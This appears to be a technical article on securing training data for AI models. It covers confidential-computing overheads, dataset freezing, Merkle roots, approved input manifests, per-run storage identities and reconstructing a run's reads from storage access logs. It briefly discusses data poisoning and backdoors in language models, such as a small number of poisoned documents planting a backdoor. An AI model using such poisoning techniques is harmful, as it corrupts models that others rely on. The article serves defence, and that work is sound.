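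Before trusting the machine, a user can ask for an attestation, in which the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result. The GPU provides a similar report about itself, and the user checks both against the manufacturers' keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases its session keys only after this check succeeds.

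This protects against platform administrators, which Level 3 does not. The Atlas framework uses such hardware to help protect provenance records. However, a launch measurement does not list the data the software reads afterward. The forum posts could enter a confidential run just as easily, unless the measured software refuses undeclared inputs.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each training job with the protection on and off, on the same disks and hardware. A model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds per training step instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token, had about 43 billion parameters and took 11% longer. When the 41-billion-parameter model used FP8, a more compact number format, the slowdown rose to 24%.

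The delay came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Computation inside each GPU was about as fast as before, so the delay depends on how much the GPUs communicate. Engineers also lose detailed GPU profiling, which the protected mode turns off to prevent leaks.

An earlier study gave a far worse impression. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, looked at a common arrangement in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model. After each batch, the GPUs pass their gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) around a ring until all of them have the combined result. Every pass needs encryption and an integrity check, and the paper gives the number of these operations as:

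4 × k × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of GPUs and k is the number of exchanges in each training step. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, made 142 exchanges per step, so four GPUs needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. Training steps took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Grouping the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced GPT-2 XL's slowdown to about 3 times.

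These numbers are not suitable for budgeting current hardware. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own software. They checked it against only one real protected GPU, so they could not test the links between GPUs. GPT-2 XL also processed a single example per GPU at each step, leaving little computation to offset the time spent on communication. The advice to send fewer, larger messages is still sensible.

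Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several hosts, which is a large gap in the eight-GPU test. On their system, the protected mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data for another host has to go through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU.

The 41-billion-parameter test allows a rough estimate of the time needed to exchange gradients between hosts. Each GPU handled about an eighth of the model. The gradients for that share take up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and in a ring of many hosts each GPU must send nearly twice that. Sending 20 gigabytes would take 2 seconds, and receiving it could take another 2, in a step that lasts about 16 seconds. Some of the transfer could happen during computation, but the total penalty might still be double what the single-host test found.

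Newer hardware may remove part of the problem. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts all connections among them. Neither gives a figure for the slowdown. A planned standard for attaching devices securely to a virtual machine could also make direct network transfers possible again, though the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

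| Isolation method | Measured cost | Test | Not covered by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second kernel (gVisor) | File reads 20–40% slower | AI agents, *Caging the Agents* | Training on GPUs |
| Virtual machine with direct GPU access | 13% longer on average, up to 37% | 1 to 8 V100 GPUs, Bitchebe and Balmau | Newer GPUs, several hosts, large language models |
| Tuned virtual machine with direct GPU access | Generally under 5% | A100 GPUs, IBM | GPUs newer than the A100 |
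| Private virtual network (VXLAN) | 1% lower throughput | 1,000 GPUs, Alibaba Cloud | Isolation of the hosts |
| Confidential computing | 11–13% longer, 24% with FP8 | 8 B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid | Several hosts, startup, attestation |

### What a slower run costs

A hypothetical training run takes 30 days and costs $10 million. If isolation makes the run 5% longer and the cost rises in proportion, isolation adds 1.5 days and $0.5 million. A 13% slowdown adds 3.9 days and $1.3 million. For a $2,000 fine-tuning job, a 13% slowdown adds $260, which is unlikely to affect the decision.

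Engineering work has to be added to this, but several runs can share it. The extra cost per run is:

extra cost = o × C + E / n

Here C is the normal cost of the run, o is the slowdown as a fraction, E is the cost of building and maintaining the isolation, and n is the number of runs that use it. If E is $2 million, ten runs use the isolation, and the slowdown is 5%, isolation adds $0.7 million to the cost of the $10 million run.

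That expense is worthwhile if it prevents a larger expected loss. Suppose a bad dataset would force the company to repeat the whole run, at a cost of $10 million. The isolation would have to reduce the chance of this by at least 7 percentage points, which is a large reduction. If the model were already widely used and the failure would cost $200 million, a reduction of 0.35 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, but the break-even point shows how much the decision depends on the harm a bad model could do.

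Several Level 3 guarantees add almost no training time. Signing the record on a separate service, clearing hosts before a run and restricting who can write to the checkpoint folder are mostly engineering tasks. A run that fills whole hosts may not need virtual machines to isolate it, because no other tenants share those hosts, but it still needs protection on the network and in storage.

There is also a good case for fully sandboxing some runs. Logs may reveal an undeclared read only after the company has paid for the training or released the model. Blocking the read prevents the company from wasting that money or releasing a model trained on undeclared data. This is most valuable for a base model that many other models will build on, since they would all inherit the flaw.

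### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance emphasizes documenting and protecting data more than sealing the training environment. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published recommendations on AI data security with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The recommendations include tracking where data came from, signing trusted versions of it and processing it on trusted infrastructure.

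In 2026 CISA and its G7 partners issued guidance on AI bills of materials, which are lists of the components in an AI system. A law firm's article on Mondaq says such a list should cover the models and their versions, the training and fine-tuning datasets with their provenance, and the software and outside services the system depends on. This includes the datasets that a Level 3 record may omit. The article cautions that a vendor's own statement may not be enough for a court case or forensic investigation, because nobody else can verify it.

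The Coalition for Secure AI goes into the most detail about training. It recommends a manifest that lists each data source's exact version, origin and checksum, along with token counts and any processing. Developers should also protect the record of how heavily training draws on each source, because an attacker could raise the share of a corrupted source without adding data. The coalition also recommends signing checkpoints, verifying them before each later use, and logging all writes to storage. Its list of defenses for the training stage includes access controls and two-person code review but not a sandbox, so an organization could follow the advice and still allow undeclared reads.

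### Choosing by stakes and run size

The stakes depend on who will rely on the model and what a hidden flaw could do. Size matters mainly because a run on one host avoids the difficult network links and usually has fewer inputs to declare. Together they suggest the following rule:

- **Experiments that nobody will deploy:** Use ordinary containers and let the platform sign the record (Level 2). Do not release the resulting weights or build another model on them without repeating the run under stronger protection.
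- **Models for ordinary use, at any size:** Meet Level 3. Use virtual machines where tenants share a host, and whole hosts with a private network where the run is large enough to fill them.
- **High-stakes runs on one host:** Use full sandboxing. This will often include the fine-tuning of a model that handles credentials or takes actions on its own. Fine-tuning takes comparatively few false examples to corrupt, and the added computing cost is small.
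- **High-stakes runs on many hosts:** Meet Level 3, block undeclared inputs at the storage system and the network, and keep independent logs. Sandbox the data preparation and any fine-tuning that fits on one host. Extend full sandboxing to the main run if many other models will depend on it or if the break-even calculation supports it.

Confidential computing is a separate choice that makes sense when the people who operate the machines might be attackers, as when a company trains a valuable model on a rented cluster. No published test covers the performance penalty for every setup, so the company should first run its actual job for an hour with the protection on and an hour with it off. That comparison would cost about $28,000 on the $10 million run.

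## Fix and restrict the inputs before the run

Before a run starts, an organization can get much of the protection a sandbox would give its training data by freezing the data, listing what the run may read, denying the run access to everything else, and making the data-loading code record what it opens. These steps need no special hardware and barely slow the training. They protect against undeclared reads and sources that change after approval, but they don't detect data that was poisoned before approval.

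A second invented run gives a sense of scale. It trains a language model on a dataset split into 12,000 files (shards) of 1 GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes) each. It also reads 20 small support files, such as the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens. Cloud storage services call each stored file an object, so this run has 12,020 declared objects.

### Freeze each dataset

Chaudhuri and colleagues put this step first because they found it hard to add provenance to existing training workflows. Google gives every dataset version a globally unique identifier, which many of its data-loading libraries can use, and records the version's SHA-256 digest, owner, format and location in a catalog. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend saving a cleaned or filtered dataset as a separate dataset, with a provenance document that links to the original.

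To freeze the example dataset, an engineer writes the shards to storage that keeps every version of an object, locks those versions against change or deletion, and computes a digest of each shard. People who can write to the dataset should not be able to write to the list of digests, because an insider with access to both could replace a shard and its digest together.

If one processor core can hash (compute digests for) 1 GiB per second, the shards take:

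12,000 GiB ÷ 1 GiB per second = 12,000 core-seconds ≈ 3.3 core-hours

That takes about 3 minutes on 64 cores if storage can deliver 64 GiB per second. At 10 GiB per second, it would take 20 minutes.

Published hashing speeds vary around this assumption. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a CPU needs 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is roughly 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. They also say a single 100 GB model can take several minutes, which implies a lower speed. The slowest result in another 2025 paper is 0.33 GB per second (26 seconds for an 8.6 GB model). Even at that speed, 64 cores would finish the example dataset in about 10 minutes.

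Some storage services can hash stored data themselves. AWS's *Compute checksums* describes how Amazon's storage service, S3, hashes billions of stored objects in one job without the customer downloading them. The job's report can take a few hours, or up to a week for some archived data. If the customer's list of objects leaves out version identifiers, the job hashes the latest version of each object, which may not be the approved one.

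S3's default checksum, CRC64NVME, catches accidental damage, but an attacker can construct a different file with the same value. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026) lists MD5, three versions of XXHash, and SHA-512. Of these, only SHA-512 is a sound defense against tampering.

For a file uploaded in parts, S3 may store a composite checksum, which AWS calculates from the checksums of the parts. The same file split differently can then produce a different value, which a reviewer may mistake for tampering. A SHA-256 digest of the whole object avoids the problem.

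Freezing the inputs fails if the run reads data other than what the engineer hashed. The job may load the latest version of a shard instead of the locked one, or someone may alter a copy on a local disk after the check. Spoczynski and Melara warn of a similar gap when a CPU checks a model before a GPU runs it. Checking the digest again when the job loads the shard would expose the change.

### Combine the digests in a Merkle tree

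A Merkle tree combines the digests of 12,000 shards into one, which is easier for a reviewer to approve. The engineer hashes each shard, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 6,000 digests. After 14 rounds of pairing and hashing, only one digest remains, called the root, and it changes if any shard changes.

The tree also lets someone prove that a shard belongs to the dataset without supplying the other shards. According to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proof needs about log₂(n) digests for n items. For 12,000 shards, that is 14 digests, or 448 bytes. Such a commitment protects the record's integrity but does not prove that the training was done correctly, according to the same paper.

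The order of the data may matter too. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a standard for attaching signed origin records to media files, warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order in which it sees the data. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training that someone else carried out, fixes the order by hashing each item together with its position:

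root = MerkleRoot(H(0 ‖ X₀), H(1 ‖ X₁), …, H(n−1 ‖ Xₙ₋₁))

Here X₀ is the first item, H is the hash function, and ‖ means concatenating the two values before hashing them. Swapping two shards now changes the root.

Two people can compute different roots from the same data if they sort the files differently or save them in different formats, so whoever computes the root needs to record the exact procedure with it. Chaudhuri and colleagues were considering Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, as a way to make the digest reproducible.

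### Choose how much detail to record

A provenance record can identify a dataset by name, by a digest of each file or by a digest of each example. The table shows what each method requires for the example run, assuming 32-byte digests and examples that average 4 KiB. At that average size, the run has about 3.1 billion examples.

| What the record identifies | Size of the record | What a checker can learn |
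|---|---|---|
| Dataset name and version | A few bytes | Which dataset the team meant to use |
| Every file | About 385 KB | Whether any file changed or went missing |
| Every example | About 100 GB | Which example changed, and whether an exact text was in the dataset |

File digests are the sensible default because storing a digest for every example adds about 0.8% to storage and complicates data preparation. The percentage is higher when examples are small. In tests on two small datasets, 64-byte digests and source labels added 5% to 6.5%.

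The extra detail is worthwhile if the organization expects questions about particular texts, for example from a copyright holder. It also helps with labeled data, where changing a label can be as harmful as changing the example. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) builds a Merkle tree for an audio dataset, with each entry covering an example's identifier, label and files. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match, so a single altered label prevents the run from starting.

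A digest can identify only exact copies of a text, because adding one space changes the digest. Showing that a text was absent is harder than showing that it was present. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to prove that a given item was not used in training, which an ordinary Merkle proof does not do.

### Check data as it reaches the GPU

Engineers can also check each example during training. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that hashes the data on the GPU. This suits setups where data moves from storage to GPU memory without passing through the CPU.

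Training programs usually shuffle their examples, which makes a root that depends on order awkward to check along the way. Sentry instead uses lattice hashing, which adds the digests together:

L = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₖ) mod q

Each digest h(x) is a list of small numbers, and mod q means that a number starts again from zero when it reaches q. Adding the digests in any order gives the same total. Sentry keeps a separate total for each data supplier and compares it with the total the supplier signed.

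With batches of 32 examples, checking on the GPU took 13% of the data-preparation time for a set of small images and 5% for a set of short texts. Checking on the CPU took 41% and 76%. The effect on the whole run could be much smaller, since data preparation is only part of it. For hashing a model, the paper reports GPU speedups of up to 500 times with lattice hashing and up to 269 times with SHA3, a standard hash function. With SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, the GPU was 1.1 to 30 times as fast as the CPU in the main tests.

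Caution is warranted partly because each of the two datasets was smaller than a single shard of the example run. Digests that support addition and subtraction also have to be much longer than ordinary ones to resist forgery. Sentry's were 64 bytes, and a cryptographer should review that choice before anyone relies on it.

A bigger drawback is that Sentry's total is complete only after the run has read the whole dataset. Language models often train on most of their text just once, so a mismatch might appear only after the company had paid for the entire run. Checking each shard's digest when the job loads it would reveal the problem immediately and would take 3.3 core-hours spread over the whole run. GPU hashing makes more sense when data bypasses the CPU or when engineers need to recheck large models often.

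### Write the manifest and have someone else approve it

The input manifest turns the frozen versions into a list of what one run may read. For the example run, with invented names and shortened digests, it might look like this:

```
run                   large-model-november
launched by           training-team
approved by           data-review

web-text, version 7
    shards            12,000
    Merkle root       sha256: 5be1...90d4
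    object list       sha256: c3f8...17ab

support files         20
    tokenizer         sha256: 88d0...4e6c
    shard index       sha256: 1f29...b37a
    (18 more)

training code         commit: e914...02fa
container image       sha256: 6b7d...c815
outside downloads     none
```

The object list is a separate file with the address, version identifier and digest of every shard. The control plane should not start a job without an approved manifest and should check the digests itself.

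Someone other than the tenant has to approve the manifest, or an insider could list the bad data in it. Google has a similar rule for software that bars any single person from changing production code without approval. An AI agent that can launch runs should not have permission to approve manifests.

An approver cannot read 12,000 GiB of text, but can realistically compare the manifest with the last approved one, investigate every difference, and confirm that each dataset version has passed its own review. Approval does not protect the run if the manifest lists a whole folder instead of fixed versions, because anyone who can write to the folder can then add inputs. It also fails if the approver accepts everything. Approvals within seconds and a long history without rejections are signs of this. Data hidden in a container image is harder to notice, although the approver should ask why an image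 has grown by several gigabytes since the last run.

Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane proposed signed manifests for training data in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), adapting a system for authenticating images, video and audio. The creator of a dataset would hash the data and labels, list the digests in a manifest and sign it. The trainer would check the signature and digests before using the data. Many dataset formats had no room for a manifest, so the manifest for `training.csv` would be a separate file named `training.csv.man`. A manifest could also point to the manifests of earlier artifacts, so a user could trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model.

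One version of the design computed a digest for each minibatch, the small group of examples that a model processes at once. Engineers often choose the minibatch size by experiment, so the dataset's creator would have needed separate digests for every possible size. The proposal also assumed that all the computers and software tools were secure. It could detect a dataset altered on its way to the trainer, but it did not stop an insider from adding a different one. C2PA's guidance cites the proposal and recommends a similar list of file addresses and digests.

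### Give each run its own identity

A manifest does little to restrict a run that can read everything in the company's storage. Programs get access through service accounts, which are identities for applications rather than people. Teams often share one account with broad permissions because it is convenient.

The control plane should instead create an account for each run, allow it to read only the objects in the manifest, and delete it when the run ends. In the support-desk example, the script's attempt to open the forum posts would then fail, and the storage log would show which run had tried. The run also has to save checkpoints and read them back after a restart, so its account needs read and write access to that run's checkpoint folder as well.

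Access policies often have size limits that make listing 12,020 objects individually impractical. The platform can instead copy the approved objects to a location that contains nothing else and give the run access to that location, which takes another 12,000 GiB of storage. Alternatively, a small gateway service can check each request against the manifest, but it must keep up with the full speed of the training job.

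Amazon's training service, SageMaker, offers a stricter arrangement called network isolation. According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), the training container gets no AWS credentials and cannot make outbound calls, even to storage. If the job uses several machines, their containers can communicate only with one another. SageMaker's own processes download the data, and AWS says the container receives it through input channels named in the job definition.

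This comes close to a hermetic run without a custom sandbox, but the customer has to turn it on because containers have internet access by default. Whoever writes the job definition also chooses the inputs, so someone still has to compare the definition with the approved manifest.

Identity restrictions fail when a script can reach data without using the restricted identity. An engineer may have left a personal access key in the code, or a machine may still hold credentials from an older account with broader access. Some stored objects are public and need no identity. The storage log may then show reads from a training machine under the wrong account, or under none. A more dependable check than the log is to regularly run a harmless job that tries to open a file outside its manifest, and have engineers investigate if the file opens.

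### Send outside downloads through a recording proxy

The safest way to use outside data is to download it before the run, freeze it and add it to the manifest. Training can then run offline. Some jobs still need to fetch something during the run, such as a software package or web search results, and a recording proxy can handle these requests.

The network blocks every route out of the training cluster except through a proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of other machines. When a job requests a file, the proxy checks the address against an allowlist, downloads the file, saves a copy with its digest, the time and the identity of the run, and passes the file on. If the source later changes, as in the attacks that used expired domains, the organization still has exactly what the run received. Later runs can use the saved copy.

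Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can log which site a job contacts but not which file it downloads. To record the contents, the proxy must decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, and the training machines must be set up to trust it. Anyone who controls such a proxy can change downloads, so it needs the same protection as the rest of the control plane.

An allowlist of websites can be too broad. Anyone can upload files to a public code or model repository, so allowing the whole site also allows downloads of whatever an attacker puts there. Approving individual files by digest is safer. The proxy's records would include an unexpected file, but someone would have to review them to notice it.

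The proxy gives no protection if a job can bypass it. AWS warns that customers who restrict internet access through their own private network settings may misconfigure them. Firewall logs can reveal attempts to connect directly, and a test job should also attempt a direct connection.

### Record what the data loaders open

The first three measures limit what a run can read. Explicit logging in the data-loading library records what it did read. For each file, the library can log the run, the dataset version, the file's digest, the time, the number of examples used, their order and how many times each was used. Storage systems usually cannot supply the details about examples, because they handle whole files.

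The library should compare each digest with the manifest and stop on a mismatch. It should also write its log to append-only storage. But the tenant's code runs in the same environment as the library and can switch off the logging or write false entries, so the log is good at catching honest mistakes but much weaker against an insider.

Besides files that a script opens through another library, it misses several kinds of read:

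- **Files opened by other programs.** A script may call a command-line tool or start a program written in another language.
- **Data from a cache or local disk.** The library may record the original download but not later reads of the copy.
- **Data inside code or images.** Examples stored in the source code or container image never pass through the data loader.
- **Additions to a running job.** Engineers may send new data to a running job through a control interface that has no logging.
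- **Reads just before a crash.** A process that fails may lose entries it has not yet saved.

Comparing counts can reveal some of these gaps. If the example run finishes with log entries for only 11,960 shards, either it skipped 40 or the logging failed. A model that trained on more tokens than the logged examples contain must have received data from somewhere else. A complete log doesn't rule out other reads, since a script can read every declared shard through the library and then open one more file without using the library. Detecting that read requires an independent source, such as the storage system's logs.

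### Data that nobody can freeze beforehand

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that datasets that grow constantly, such as anonymized search logs, may need a more specialized approach. One option is to divide the stream into segments. Every hour, the system that writes the records closes the current segment to new records and computes its digest. The training run may read only closed segments.

If all the segments a run needs have closed before it starts, the manifest can list them as usual. If the run needs newer data, the approver can accept a rule, such as "closed segments from this source, up to 50 GiB a day", and the control plane adds each segment's digest to the manifest's record when the segment arrives. Stokes and colleagues also allowed for checking streamed datasets continuously during training.

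Adding a record to a closed segment changes the segment's digest. False records sent before the segment closes can't be detected this way, although a sudden rise in volume from one source may reveal the attack. People may also have a right to have their data deleted. Deletion requires a new version of the dataset, but in a Merkle tree of 12,000 shards the organization only has to rehash the affected shard and recompute the 14 digests above it.

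In reinforcement learning, the run creates its own examples. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody can hash these answers in advance, but the manifest can fix the starting weights, prompts, grader, and software environments that produce them.

The run should save every answer with its score, its digest and the identity of the checkpoint that produced it. Engineers cannot count on generating the same answers again, because sampling is random and small differences in computation can change the text. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a million answers of 10,000 tokens each take up 40 GB at 4 bytes per token. If people score the answers, the run should save their ratings too, because a malicious rater can reward bad answers.

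The inputs to these runs are also harder to fix and restrict. SageMaker's prebuilt reinforcement learning container does not support network isolation because it needs access to storage. If the model can search the web during training, the proxy has to save every page it receives. If the grader is another company's model, that company may change it without notice. Engineers can avoid this by running a fixed copy of the grader. Otherwise, they can send it the same test answers every day and investigate when the scores change.

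## Collect the storage system's access logs

Log harvesting uses the storage systems' access logs to reconstruct the list of what a training run read. The storage systems write these logs themselves, so the tenant's code cannot leave out an entry.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Switch on read logging for every store the run can reach.
2. Select the entries that belong to the run, by its identity and its start and end times.
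3. Work out which version of each object the run received.
4. Match the objects to datasets.
5. Remove duplicate entries and add up the rest.

The example run reads its 12,000 shards twice, so the main line of the result should be "web-text, version 7: 12,000 objects, 24,000 GiB". A reviewer can then compare the result with the input manifest.

### Switch on logging before the run

Storage services often leave read logging off by default. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, Google always logs changes to a storage system's configuration, but it logs reads only if the customer turns on Data Access logs. Amazon's S3 can log reads in two ways, and the customer has to set up each one. Server access logs list the requests made to a bucket, which is a top-level container of objects. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in a customer's account, can log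 the same requests as "data events", with more detail about who made them.

The logs must cover everything the run could open, which is usually much more than the manifest lists. If the support-desk company logs only the bucket that holds the approved transcripts, a script can read the forum posts from another bucket without being recorded. An engineer could easily make this mistake when trying to save money. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* describes CloudTrail filters that keep only events from certain folders or drop frequent events of little value. A filter that keeps only events from the declared folders would discard the entries the reviewer most needs. Dropping requests that only look up an object's size and date is much safer.

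A sensible starting list for log collection is every bucket and file system that the run's account has permission to read, plus shared caches and public buckets. The logs will still omit some reads, such as those from a copy already on a local disk.

New settings also take time to work. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that S3 may log only some requests in the hour after a customer turns on these logs. The same can happen after the customer changes where the logs are sent. An engineer can avoid the problem by turning the logs on a day early, reading a test file from each bucket, and starting the run only once the test entries have arrived.

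### What one entry proves

AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* defines 29 fields for an S3 entry. The entry below uses that format for one read in the example run, with invented values and most of the fields left out:

```
request_time      2026-11-03T09:14:27.000Z
requester         arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/
                  run-large-model-november/host-041
remote_ip         10.20.4.41
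operation         REST.GET.OBJECT
bucket_name       training-data
key_name          web-text/v7/shard-04417
version_id        Qm3x...81Ta
http_status       206
bytes_sent_size   8388608
object_size       1073741824
request_id        7B1D09C2A4E65F38
```

| Field | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request time | When S3 received the request | When, or whether, the model trained on the data |
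| Requester | Whose credentials the request used | Which program or person was using them |
| Remote IP | The apparent network address of the requester | The real machine, if a proxy made the request |
| Operation and status | S3 sent part of an object (206); a refused attempt would have status 403 | What the program did with the data |
| Bucket and key | The object's address | Which dataset the object belongs to |
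| Version ID | The version that the request named | The version served, if the request named none |
| Bytes sent and object size | The run received 8 MiB of a 1 GiB shard | Which 8 MiB |
| Request ID | This is a distinct request | Whether the program was retrying an earlier one |

None of the 29 fields is a digest of the object. The entry therefore shows what data the run received only if someone hashed that version earlier and nobody could change it afterward.

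Some of the other fields contain text the requester chooses, and an insider could use them to hide a read. Yelp (2025) found this problem in the older, space-separated text format of S3's logs. S3 copies the requesting program's name into the line without escaping quotation marks. Stray quotation marks in the name break the pattern that splits the line into fields, and the whole row comes out empty. Yelp had received real requests with malicious text in these fields. Its parser now keeps the request ID and the object's address even if it can't read the rest of the line, and Yelp advises engineers not to ignore empty rows.

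Sending S3 server access logs to Amazon CloudWatch Logs avoids the parsing, because the entries arrive with named fields, as in the example. Customers can also search the entries and set alarms there. AWS announced this newer option in *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (2026).

### Turn entries into a list of dataset versions

If the control plane gave the run its own account, the harvesting program selects the run's entries by keeping every entry for that account from launch to the final save, with a few minutes' margin in case the clocks disagree. If several jobs share an account, the program has to match the machine addresses in the log against the job scheduler's record of which run had which machine at the time. This can't separate the entries of two runs that share a machine.

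A job can also label its own requests. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* explains that S3 ignores any request parameter whose name begins with "x-" but copies it into the log. Google Cloud accepts up to four custom labels per request, and gives a job identifier as an example. Labels can add details that the storage system doesn't log, such as the byte range. However, the tenant's code writes them, so an undeclared read could carry another job's label or none. It is therefore safer to select log entries by account name.

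**Find the object version.** S3 logs a version ID only if the request named one. Many programs just ask for the latest version, and the harvesting program then has to work out which one that was:

version read at time t = newest version created at or before t

If a read request didn't specify a version, working out which one it returned requires a history of every version and its creation time, including versions since deleted. S3's text logs round times to the second, so the version is uncertain if someone replaced the object in the same second as the read. It is more reliable to make the data loader specify a version in every request, and to investigate any read that doesn't.

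The manifest's object list gives an exact dataset match for declared data. For other objects, the program can look up the object's folder in the organization's dataset catalog. An object that matches no dataset should stay in the result under its raw address, because it may be the most important entry.

Object names can cause errors here. S3 replaces special characters in names with codes, and Yelp found that it usually does this twice but only once for some operations. The logged name `foo-%2525Y` could mean `foo-%Y` or `foo-%25Y`, and a program that decodes it the wrong number of times will attribute the read to the wrong object. Matching can also be slow. In one Yelp query over about 70,000 rows, searching by pattern took more than five minutes, while matching folder names exactly took two seconds.

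A script might copy the forum posts into its own checkpoint folder and train on the copy, so the program should count the original as an input to the run. S3 and Google Cloud both log a copy as two entries, one for the read and one for the write, and Google Cloud's read entry can include the destination. If another job made the copy, the read of the original appears under that job's account, so the program also has to check who wrote each object that the run read.

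S3 sometimes delivers the same log entry twice. These duplicates can be removed by request ID, since each real read has its own ID. Deleting entries just because they look alike could remove half of the real reads in the example run, which reads every part of every shard twice, once in each pass. Yelp's daily job skips any request ID already in its table, which also makes it safe to rerun after a failure.

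The program can then add up the bytes. A shard that the run read in full twice should account for 2 GiB. A lower total means that the run skipped something or that entries are missing. A correct total doesn't prove that the run read the whole shard, since 256 reads of the same 8 MiB would also add up to 2 GiB.

The list isn't final when the run ends, because some log entries arrive late. Yelp reports that less than 0.001% of its S3 entries arrived more than a couple of days late, but some took nine days. At that rate, up to about 31 of the example run's 3,072,000 entries could still be missing after two days. Engineers could make a provisional list at the end of the run and a final one ten days later.

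### What four systems record and promise

The table compares Amazon's two logs with Google's and with those of Lustre, a file system common on supercomputers. None of them reliably identifies both which version of a file a run read and which part of it.

| Log | Object version | Byte range | Caller identity | Delay | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 server access logs | Only if the request names it | No, only the number of bytes | Account or role | Usually a few hours | Best effort |
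| CloudTrail data events for S3 | Should appear if the request names it | No, but some entries give the number of bytes | User or role, with session details | About 5 minutes | Best effort |
| Google Cloud Storage audit logs | May appear in detailed mode if the request names it | Not among the documented fields | Account's email address, with exceptions | No figure given | No guarantee given |
| Lustre changelogs | No, only a file identifier | No | User and group numbers, machine address | Depends on how often someone collects them | No guarantee given |

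**Amazon S3.** AWS says that S3 rarely loses or duplicates server access log entries, but that the log "is not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". Lost entries hardly matter for the declared data, because each shard produces 256 entries over the two passes and would still appear in the log if a few were missing.

If S3 loses even one log entry, the logs could miss a read of a small undeclared file. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a simple backdoor would come to roughly 2 MB of text, which a script could read in a single request, leaving a single log entry. An attacker can't choose which entries S3 loses, so the chance of escaping detection this way is small, but the absence of an entry doesn't prove that the file was never read.

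CloudTrail is faster, with an average delay of about five minutes according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. If the customer has misconfigured the destination, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days. In the hypothetical $10 million run, a three-hour delay in learning of a bad read would waste about $42,000, compared with $1,200 for a five-minute delay.

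The two Amazon logs also complement each other. According to AWS, only server access logs record object sizes and failed authentication attempts. CloudTrail adds details of the caller's session and can deliver entries to the requester's account as well as the bucket owner's. An organization that collects both logs can match their entries by request ID, and an entry missing from one may be present in the other.

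In Google Cloud Storage, a standard log entry for a read gives the account's email address and the object's path. Customers can turn on a detailed mode that adds each request's parameters, which should include the object version if the request named one. The byte range may still be missing, because programs normally send it in a different part of the request. Google Cloud does not guarantee the extra detail and says it may be empty in rare cases.

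The caller's identity is sometimes missing too. Google does not log access to public objects in these audit logs, and it removes the email address from some browser downloads. A customer's forum post, *principalEmail missing from PERMISSION_DENIED storage.objects.get logs*, shows a log entry for a successful read with the caller's email address and reports that entries for refused attempts had none. If that still happens, a company could see that someone tried to open the stored forum posts but not which run made the attempt.

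Google also puts reading an object's contents in the same category as looking up its size or date. The security company Mitiga criticized the logs for not distinguishing these events and cited S3 as a better example. Harvesting these logs is likely to produce false alarms, because a program that only checked whether a file existed may appear to have read it.

The **Lustre** file system stores the names and permissions of files (metadata) on one set of servers and their contents on another. A job asks a metadata server to open a file and then reads the contents from the other servers. Buisson (2017), in slides for the storage company DataDirect Networks, proposed auditing Lustre through its changelogs, which record activity on the metadata server. The changelogs can therefore show that a job opened a file, but not how much of it the job read.

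Buisson later added entries for refused attempts, which are off by default. The sample entry for this feature, with its sequence number and some codes removed, looks like this:

```
NOPEN  15:45:44.947406626  2017.08.31
t=[0x200000402:0x1:0x0]  u=500:500
nid=10.128.11.158@tcp  m=-w-
```

The entry shows that user 500, in group 500, tried to open a file for writing from the machine at the given address. The file appears only as an identifier, so the program has to look up its path, preferably before anyone deletes the file. The entry doesn't name a run either, so the program has to find it in the scheduler's records, which isn't possible if two of the user's jobs were on the same machine at the time.

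Lustre has no equivalent of S3's version IDs, and a file keeps its identifier when someone overwrites its contents. Engineers can compensate by writing each dataset version to a new read-only folder and checking the files' digests when the job loads them.

IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* says that the logs for Spectrum Scale, another cluster file system, include even an administrator's direct access from a cluster machine. But IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions* lists a single OPEN event for reading, writing and creating a file, and some commands that only list a folder also trigger it.

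According to HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*, if one user reads the same file several times from one address within a set interval (60 minutes by default), HPE's file system logs only one read. Two quick passes over a small dataset would therefore look like one. The system also holds new log entries in memory for up to 10 seconds or 128 operations before saving them, so a crash could presumably erase them.

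### Log volume and cost

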